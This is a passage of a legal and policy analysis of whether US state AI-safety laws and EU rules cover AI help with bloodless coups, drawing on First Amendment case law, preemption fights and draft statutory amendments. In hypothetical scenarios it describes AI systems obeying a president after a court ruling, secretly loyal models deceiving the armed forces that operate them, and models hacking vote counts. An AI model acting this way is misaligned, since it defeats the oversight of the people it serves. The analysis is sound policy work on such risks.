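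### Assessing the risk in private

Keeping the assessment confidential does not avoid the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law on children's online privacy and safety. The law required a business to assess, before launching a service that children were likely to use, whether the service might expose them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, among other dangers, and to write a timed plan to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued to block the law.

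California argued that only the state would see the reports. The Ninth Circuit replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government. It applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions on a controversial subject and act as the state's censors by limiting any content they had called harmful. The judges thought the state could have used less restrictive measures, such as voluntary filters, education and existing criminal law. Their injunction against the assessment duty was still in force in March 2026.

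The decision worried privacy lawyers. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) counts 18 state consumer privacy laws that require assessments of high-risk data processing. However, the Ninth Circuit tried to limit its ruling. It said that a duty to measure "certain types of risks" and disclose them to the government might not be a problem. The judges objected to this duty because the risk to be measured was exposure to disfavoured speech.

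That distinction would split an assessment of coup risk into actions and speech. Continuing to command drones after a court has ordered the model to stop, or breaking into vote-counting computers, would count as action. Writing effective propaganda for a junta would count as speech, and a state that made companies assess and reduce that risk would come close to the law that the judges blocked. Planning is harder to classify, since a plan consists of words but the danger comes from what officers do with it. The weapons clause in the existing laws raises the same difficulty, because a model's expert help with a pathogen also consists of words.

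### Rulings on AI disclosure and election deepfakes

Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train it. In an early test of AI disclosure duties, the developer xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law modest on its face but considers the lawsuit worth following because it previews constitutional arguments.

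In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge continued. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also found "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not declare the law constitutional. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Even a final victory for California would do little to help defend a law on coups, because a list of datasets is much more factual than a judgement about political danger.

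Judges have been less receptive to laws on election deepfakes. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block some of these deepfakes (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He held that the law conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Later that month, he struck down a second law on First Amendment grounds. That law let people sue those who posted deceptive election deepfakes and required labels on satire.

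In the stolen election scenario, these rulings make it legally safer for a state to target the break-in than the false messages. The First Amendment does not protect hacking a vote-counting computer, but it strongly protects political speech, even when some of it is false.

### When help with a coup is protected speech

A duty to make models refuse requests would be the hardest of the three to defend, because it restricts what users can learn. A company may train its model to refuse almost anything, since the First Amendment binds governments, not private businesses. But if a state orders the refusal, a court will ask whether the state could have banned the answer directly.

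Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech. But users have their own First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people submit a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A user who wants a model to explain how juntas take power could make a similar claim.

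The Supreme Court has long distinguished between advocating revolution as an idea and urging people to carry it out. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), it reversed the convictions of 14 Communist Party leaders in California for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The trial judge had not told the jury that advocating an abstract doctrine is lawful. To convict, jurors had to find that the defendants urged people to do something, not merely to believe in something.

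*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) further narrowed the government's power to punish advocacy. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence after he told a rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. The Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

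A tailored operational plan fits neither case well, because it may not urge anyone to act and the coup may be months away. Courts have usually treated such material as aiding a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed closely. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book.

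*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives states some further support. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the federal government could forbid Americans to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The majority reasoned that expert help of any kind could free up the group's resources for violence and make it appear more legitimate. But Americans could still praise the group independently, and the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. A state therefore could not safely rely on the case to stop an AI model from advising an American opposition party.

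| Request to a model | Closest case | Could a state require the model to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A history of successful coups, or a novel about one | *Yates*, *Brandenburg* | No |
| An essay arguing that the army should depose the government | *Yates* | No |
| A message urging an armed crowd to storm the legislature immediately | *Brandenburg* | Probably, if the crowd is likely to obey |
| A timetable for named units to seize named buildings, for an officer who says he will use it | *Rice* | Probably |

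A novelist might ask for almost the same timetable for seizing power as an officer who plans to use it, and a model often can't tell their purposes apart. A company that faced a penalty for every mistake would train its model to refuse both, and the novelist would lose lawful speech. A duty to refuse would therefore be easier to defend if it applied only where the user had revealed that they intended to carry out the plan. Careful plotters could evade that duty by lying about their purpose, but courts might strike down a broader one.

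### Vague terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it prohibits, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that a business can study the law in advance and ask the authorities what it means, and that civil penalties do less harm than criminal ones. But courts apply a stricter test when a law affects speech, because companies unsure what it prohibits may suppress lawful speech to be safe.

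The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) shows how the stricter test works. California's children's law also barred businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The state gave clear examples, such as connecting a child with an abuser. The judges were more concerned about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the law gave no guidance. The knowledge requirement didn't solve this problem, because a business can't know it is causing a harm if nobody can say what counts as harm.

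California also defended the phrase "best interests of children" by pointing to its long use in family law. The Ninth Circuit answered that a family court judge applies it to one child, with a full record of the facts, while a business would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service.

A law against "undermining democracy" would have the same defect. A court might apply the phrase sensibly to one government after hearing the evidence, but a developer would have to apply it beforehand to every country where people use its model. Nearly everyone would agree that the phrase covers sending tanks to parliament, but Americans disagree about whether it covers voter-identification laws, redrawn electoral districts and proposals to add judges to the Supreme Court, and each party accuses the other of undermining democracy. Because much of this activity is political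 speech, a court would probably apply the stricter test, and the scope for politicised enforcement would count against the law.

"Preventing certification of an election by force or fraud" is much clearer. Certification is a formal act, the law specifies which officials perform it and by when, and courts have long experience deciding what counts as force and fraud. A developer could tell that the phrase excludes a lawsuit to delay certification and a peaceful march outside the counting centre.

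Some cases would remain difficult. After the 2020 election, a group of Michigan Republicans signed a certificate that falsely named them as the state's presidential electors. The state prosecuted them, but in September 2025 a judge dismissed the charges against 15 of them because prosecutors had not shown intent to commit fraud. A developer whose model had drafted the certificate could reasonably have been unsure whether it was helping with a fraud or with a bad legal theory. But difficult cases do not make a law void if its central meaning is clear.

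The narrower phrase would also not cover the officers' coup, which involves no election, or an incumbent who cancels an election before anyone votes. A legislature would have to describe those cases separately.

### The state's best replies

A state's best argument would be that it is regulating product safety. It could base the duty on tests of what a model does, such as whether it keeps obeying a president after a court has ruled against him, and ask the company for the results. The law would then resemble the health and safety warnings that the Supreme Court did not question in *NIFLA*, and the Ninth Circuit's remark about "certain types of risks" would support the state's argument.

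Confidentiality would help a law requiring coup assessments more than it helped the children's law. The Ninth Circuit accepted that confidentiality reduced the burden on businesses, but thought it might also defeat the children's law's aim of informing the public. A coup assessment would mainly be meant to warn officials, so the state could keep it secret without weakening its case.

Under strict scrutiny, the state would easily show a compelling interest. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court called protection from armed internal attack the "ultimate value" of any society. Narrow tailoring would be harder to prove, since a developer could point to existing criminal law as a less restrictive alternative. The state could answer, as it could not in the children's case, that prosecutors can do little against plotters who have succeeded in taking power.

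*Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the Supreme Court is moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which would make the more lenient *Zauderer* test the starting point. That would help defend requirements to disclose test results, but would do much less for requirements to disclose opinions about legitimacy, which are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The federal appeals courts that cover New York and Illinois also need not follow the Ninth Circuit.

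A developer would also struggle to have the whole law struck down before the state applied it to anyone. The developer would usually have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, and a category that mainly concerned drones, hacking and forged results would have many constitutional applications. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the entire children's law because NetChoice had not documented how the law would work across all the businesses it covered. NetChoice had more success challenging the assessment duty, because that duty required every covered business to form an opinion about harmful content.

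A state that lost a vagueness challenge could redraft its law. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that California could remove the vague terms from its children's law and keep the substance. Newer laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit those terms. A legislature could also prepare for such a ruling by putting seizure of power in a separate clause, so that a court could strike down that clause and leave the duties on weapons and cyberattacks in force.

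### Federal preemption

A state law that satisfies the First Amendment can still be preempted, meaning that a valid federal law displaces it and leaves it without effect. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 works indirectly against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of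 the First Amendment. A state that added a political category to its disclosure duties would be an obvious target.

The litigation has not yet settled how far the administration can go. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. This suggests that a lawsuit can pressure a legislature even if the federal government never wins it. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

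Congress could settle the matter but has not. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws it considered too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

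A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed in June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk used the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. The definition would thus have excluded a bloodless coup, and the draft would have stopped states from covering one in their own rules for developers.

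Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state that later required developers to cover seizures of power in their frameworks would probably breach that rule. But the bill preserves state procurement rules, so a state could still require an assessment of that risk for any model it bought.

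The November 2026 midterm elections have changed the prospects for preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Trahan is rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws. Under that version, a state could add seizures of power to a list that otherwise matched the federal one. The outcome is less clear for a state law that named coups but required weaker audits, because somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

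Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. The Democrats hold 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on the bill, and they are well short of a veto-proof majority in either house.

California's law, in AGORA's copy, lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state's Office of Emergency Services has designated as equivalent or stricter. That provision does not cover the duty to assess catastrophic risks. California could therefore accept federal incident reports and still require developers to assess risks that federal law leaves out, unless Congress forbade it.

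## Wording that would bring help with a coup within the law

To cover bloodless seizures of power, the American states would have to change both the harms their laws count and the AI model behavior they list. Legislators could borrow wording from earlier American bills and an African treaty.

### Earlier American drafts

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a category for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which might have covered a bloodless coup. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, and the other harms on this list were physical or financial. Judges could also read such an open phrase too broadly. In a discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader expected California's supreme court to interpret the bill in whatever way seemed "politically convenient".

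The bill's narrower clauses offer better wording. In the later version reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the cyberattack clause covers a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack as well as one that carries it out, and the crime clause covers aiding and abetting. Similar wording could cover a model that only advises coup plotters. However, the crime clause still requires death, injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it applies only to crimes in California's Penal Code, while most of the state's election crimes are in a separate Elections Code.

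New York's original RAISE Act also referred to crimes in general. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered conduct that would be a crime under the state's penal law if a human did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. The model still had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", and the harm had to meet the act's original threshold. The text quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act* measured the financial part of that threshold in damages to "rights in money or property". This wording slightly strengthens the argument that plotters who capture a treasury deprive the rightful government of its property.

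The March 2026 amendment replaced New York's general reference to crimes with California's four named crimes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor had threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's or veto it. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone objected specifically to the broader wording.

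A federal bill comes closer to covering seizures of power. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, defines "adverse AI incidents" without any minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Three items on its list are relevant:

- **Scheming:** an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true objectives. This fits the chief executive's model, which deceives the armed forces that operate it.
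- **Critical infrastructure:** an incident threatens its safety or reliability. The Department of Homeland Security has treated election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, so this should cover hacking the vote count.
- **Civil liberties:** an incident involves "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The "and" is a drafting flaw, because a company could argue that an incident must erode all three.

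The bill also covers attempts, so it could apply to a foiled plot. It would make developers join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over weights and training data on request, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing. But the Secretary of Energy reports to the president, so the programme would be a poor safeguard against a presidential self-coup.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, names no risks. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", which identify an AI system's risks and choose how to measure them. Earlier versions gave more direction. One, described in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), aimed to prevent "personal injury and property damage". By July, the bill referred to "reasonably foreseeable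 risks" from use or misuse, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

An auditor could therefore test whether a model helps with coups, but no developer has to hire one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that an early version of the bill would have given certified developers immunity from some lawsuits. The only incentive in the enacted law is that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence. The law's working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, could still develop tests for help with a coup before any legislature requires them.

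### The African Charter's definition

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* requires neither deaths nor financial loss. Article 23 lists five "illegal means of accessing or maintaining power":

1. a coup against a democratically elected government
2. an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government
3. the replacement of such a government by armed dissidents or rebels
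4. an incumbent's refusal to hand over power to the winner of "free, fair and regular elections"
5. a change to the constitution or other laws that infringes the principles of democratic change of government

The officers' coup clearly qualifies if the government they remove was democratically elected. The compliant machine qualifies if the head of government has lost an election, but the wording fits less well if he cancels the election, because then there is no winner. The African Union's list isn't exhaustive, so it could still treat a cancelled election as unconstitutional. An American law should name cancelled elections explicitly, since developers need to know in advance what to assess.

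Akamo and Ukeje (2023) argue in *The Loophole in Chapter 8 Article 23 (D) and (E)* that incumbents can exploit the article by manipulating elections. The article covers incumbents who refuse to hand over power to the winner, but an incumbent who rigs the count appears to have won.

The ban on undemocratic legal changes could cover part of the slow entrenchment. In *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union*, Wiebusch and Murray apply the idea to leaders who alter or reinterpret term limits to stay in office. The ban would not cover selective tax audits or police surveillance, which require no change in the law.

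The Charter binds states, and the African Union's Peace and Security Council decides when to suspend one. A developer can't wait for such a decision, but it could base test scenarios on past suspensions, such as those of Niger and Gabon after their coups in 2023.

### The elements of rebellion, sedition and election fraud

American legislators could instead refer to existing crimes. The table sets out the main candidates.

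| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Is force necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion or insurrection, 18 U.S.C. § 2383 | Someone incited, started, assisted or joined a rebellion or insurrection against the authority or laws of the United States, or gave it aid or comfort | The section doesn't mention force, but courts would probably require force or a threat of it |
| Seditious conspiracy, 18 U.S.C. § 2384 | Two or more people agreed to overthrow the US government, oppose its authority, obstruct federal law or seize federal property | Yes |
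| Federal ballot fraud, 52 U.S.C. § 20511 | Someone knowingly and wilfully deprived a state's residents of a fair federal election by obtaining, casting or counting ballots known to be false | No |
| Conspiracy against rights, 18 U.S.C. § 241 | Two or more people agreed to injure, threaten or intimidate someone in the exercise of a federal right, such as voting | No |
| California election crimes, Elections Code §§ 18500 and 18564 | Someone committed fraud in connection with a vote, or tampered with a voting system | No |

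Section 2383 doesn't define insurrection. In *Anderson v. Griswold* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court interpreted the same word in the Fourteenth Amendment and said it covers a "public use of force or threat of force" by a group. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision on other grounds.

Force need not injure anyone. A jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, leader of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The evidence included rifles that his followers had stored in a Virginia hotel and never used. Even if everyone surrenders, officers who send armed soldiers to occupy a parliament have probably agreed to use force if necessary.

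A force requirement would exclude a bloodless coup that relies on deception or obedience. Suppose the officers use AI to forge an order sending loyal regiments away from the capital, lock ministers out of the government's computers, and announce that the government has resigned. They have taken power without using or threatening force. An incumbent may also stay in office unlawfully without threatening anyone if AI systems keep collecting taxes and issuing permits on his orders.

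The election crimes avoid this problem, but they cover a false vote count more clearly than false messages. Federal prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey under § 241 for posting images in 2016 that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. An appeals court reversed his conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

Conspiracy also requires at least two people, so a chief executive who plots with only a model might not meet the definition. The test in the state laws is what crime a model's conduct would be if a human had committed it, so the model could arguably count as the second conspirator. A new clause should make this explicit.

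The federal laws against rebellion and seditious conspiracy protect only the United States. The closest federal criminal law on coups abroad is the Neutrality Act, which prohibits launching military expeditions from American soil against countries at peace with the United States. Prosecutors used it against US residents who took part in a failed coup in the Gambia in 2014. The Act would not cover foreign officers who used an American company's model to overthrow their own government.

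### Adding crimes to the list

Four possible amendments would change the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and each would need an act of the state's legislature. The simplest would only add crimes to the existing list.

> **Illustration:** After "theft", insert "rebellion, insurrection, seditious conspiracy, or fraud in the casting or counting of votes".

This amendment would achieve very little, because the no-oversight condition and the harm test would both still apply. An unsupervised AI that kills or injures more than 50 people during a coup has usually committed murder or assault, which the law already lists. The amendment might also cover a case in which an AI forges orders that trick two regiments into fighting each other, since the deception itself might not be an assault.

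A developer would therefore have little new to test. It could add a mutiny or a disputed vote count to the simulations it uses to check whether a model would commit violence or hack without human supervision.

### Removing the human-oversight condition

A second amendment would put the political crimes in their own clause, without the condition that the model act unsupervised.

The law could, for example, cover a model "engaging in or aiding conduct that would constitute rebellion, insurrection, seditious conspiracy or election fraud if a human with the required mental state had committed it, whether or not a human directs the model."

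The reference to a mental state comes from an earlier draft of SB 1047, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). These crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and there is no agreed way to prove what a model intends. The draft avoided this problem by basing the test on what crime the act would be if a human had done it with the necessary intent.

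This amendment would cover a model that advises officers who plan to overthrow the US government, but only if the risk also meets the harm test.

The clause would also cover AI systems that use deadly force on a president's orders to keep him in office after his term. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for many official acts, and a company might argue that obeying such a president could not be criminal. But the clause treats the model's conduct as if a human had committed it, and the president's immunity doesn't extend to everyone who carries out his orders.

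The developer would have to test models that people are directing. For example, it could put a model on a simulated military staff, tell the model halfway through the exercise that a court has declared the operation unlawful, and record whether it continues to help.

### A clause on assistance

The weapons clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53, which already covers expert help to human attackers, is a better model than the list of crimes. A similar clause for seizures of power could describe the conduct directly, without depending on the elements of any crime.

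The law could, for example, cover "providing expert-level assistance with, or labor for, an attempt to take or keep control of a national or state government by force, threats, fraud, or refusal to leave office when a legal term ends."

The clause needs the word "labor" because AI could help a coup most by replacing people. Writing a single tax notice or patrol order requires no expertise, but a model that handles millions of them can keep a usurper's government running. The word "fraud" covers forged orders, which the clause would miss if it required force. The clause also applies to coups in other countries.

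A developer would need two kinds of test. In the first, experienced officers and officials would judge whether the model's plan for a coup in an imaginary capital was as good as a competent expert's. In the second, researchers would count how many people a simulated takeover needed with and without the model. If the number fell from 500 to 20, for instance, the takeover would no longer need most of the people who might have refused to take part.

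The harm test is again the main weakness, because a developer that expected a peaceful takeover would have no duty to manage the risk, however much its model helped.

### A third kind of harm

The fourth state-law amendment would add a political harm to deaths and dollars.

For example, after the $1 billion threshold, drafters could insert "or the loss of lawful control of a national or state government, including through the unlawful closure of its legislature, cancellation of an election, or retention of an office".

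This wording removes the need to predict casualties or put a monetary value on an election. It also excludes less serious cases, such as the capture of a town council or a trade union. The word "unlawful" matters because governments sometimes postpone elections legally. Ukraine's president, for example, stayed in office after his five-year term ended in May 2024 because Ukrainian law prohibits elections under martial law.

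With the list of conduct unchanged, this amendment would cover the stolen election if an AI hacked the vote count without supervision. It would probably also cover the chief executive's model, since a secretly loyal model can be read as evading its user's control. It would not cover the officers' coup, where the model only advises.

The change would affect other parts of the law that refer to catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report a completed bloodless coup if its model's conduct was on the list, because the risk would have materialised. An employee in California who warned of such a coup could also invoke the protection for reports about catastrophic risk, but would still have to show a danger to public health or safety.

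Developers would have to add replicas of election systems to their hacking tests and check the models they sell to governments for secret loyalties. They would also have to estimate whether a successful attack could change who governs, much as they already estimate whether one could kill people.

### Guidance or a fifth specified risk in Europe

The EU could act without changing the AI Act. Signatories to the Code must already consider concentration of power, so the AI Office could publish guidance on how they should do so.

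For example, the wording could be "Signatories should assess whether a model could do work that people unlawfully taking or keeping governmental power would otherwise need many willing supporters to do."

The AI Office could adopt this wording fastest. Companies could still conclude that the risk wasn't systemic, but that would be harder if they had tested only the quality of a model's advice.

A fifth specified risk would remove that choice for companies that sign.

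For illustration, the wording could be "Unlawful seizure of power: risks from enabling a person or small group to take or keep governmental power in breach of the applicable constitution."

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office can encourage and facilitate a review of the Code. Signatories would then have to assess the risk for every model the chapter covers and define capability tiers for it. One tier might cover models that can plan a takeover as well as a staff officer could, and a higher one might cover models that can replace most of a ministry's staff.

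A company that objected could decline to sign the revised Code, as Meta did with the original in July 2025. It could also argue that the Act's definition, which the Code can't widen, doesn't cover seizures of power. Adding the risk to the Code would therefore work best if the Commission also published its reasons for thinking the definition does cover them.

### How the amendments compare

The table applies each amendment to the five test cases. "With casualties" means the risk must also meet the existing threshold for casualties or damage.

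| Amendment | Officers' coup | Chief executive's model | Compliant machine | Stolen election | Slow entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add crimes to the list | No | Possibly, with casualties | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Also remove the oversight condition | Only against the US government, with casualties | Only against the US government, with casualties | Only if the systems use force in the US, with casualties | Probably not | No |
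| Assistance clause | With casualties | With casualties | With casualties | Probably not | No |
| Third kind of harm | No | Probably | Probably not | Yes, if an unsupervised AI hacks the count | No |
| Assistance clause and third kind of harm together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Office guidance | Companies must consider it | Companies must consider it, if the model is within the Act | Companies must consider it for the model | Companies must consider it; the Code already covers large-scale hacking | Only if the guidance includes gradual change |
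| Fifth specified risk | Yes | Yes, if the model is within the Act | Yes, for the model | Yes | Doubtful |

A state that wanted to cover bloodless coups would therefore need both the assistance clause and the third kind of harm. Because the definition requires a single incident, it would still not cover the slow entrenchment. A legislature could restore the dropped words "scheme or course of conduct", but developers would then have to judge years of apparently lawful government decisions.

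### Protest, campaigning, journalism and resistance

Any of these amendments could lead cautious companies to make their models refuse lawful political requests.

The wording of an assistance clause determines whether it covers disruptive protests. In 2014, students in Taiwan occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to oppose a trade agreement with China. They stopped the chamber from working but weren't trying to take over the government, so the sample assistance clause would exclude them because it requires an attempt to take or keep control. Seditious conspiracy is broader in one respect, because it includes agreements to obstruct any federal law by force. Adding that crime to the clause could make a developer worry about protesters who push past a police line to stop a deportation.

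"Fraud" needs a narrow meaning when applied to campaigns. If the word covered every misleading political claim, a developer might have to treat ordinary attack advertisements as steps towards a coup. A legislature could limit it to false votes, false counts, forged official orders and lies about how or when to vote. The stolen election would still qualify because the count was altered, even if some of the campaign's messages did not.

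A journalist investigating a plot may need to know which regiments guard the capital and who commands them. The state laws exclude publicly available information, but that exclusion might not cover an original analysis of a current army. Developers could give a model pairs of similar requests, one from a plotter and one from a reporter or novelist, and measure how often it refused each. If a safeguard blocked both equally often, it would be filtering requests by subject rather than by danger.

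Resistance to a dictatorship is the hardest case, because the people resisting may be trying to remove a government by force. Portuguese officers did this in April 1974, and their coup led to democratic elections a year later. The African Charter's provisions on coups and rebels protect only democratically elected governments. Germany's constitution goes further and recognises a right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order when no other remedy is available.

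An American law could similarly exclude attempts to restore an elected government or replace one that prevents free elections. But plotters often claim to be doing this. Myanmar's generals justified their 2021 coup by alleging fraud in an election their opponents had won. A developer would need evidence beyond the user's account, such as reports from independent election observers.

State officials would also have to judge foreign governments, which could create a constitutional problem. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the US Supreme Court struck down the application of an Oregon inheritance law that had led state judges to assess conditions in communist countries, because those assessments intruded on federal control of foreign affairs. A state could reduce this risk by limiting the clause to the federal government and American states. The clause would then not require developers to consider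 coups abroad, but it would also give them less reason to make their models refuse to help people living under a dictatorship.
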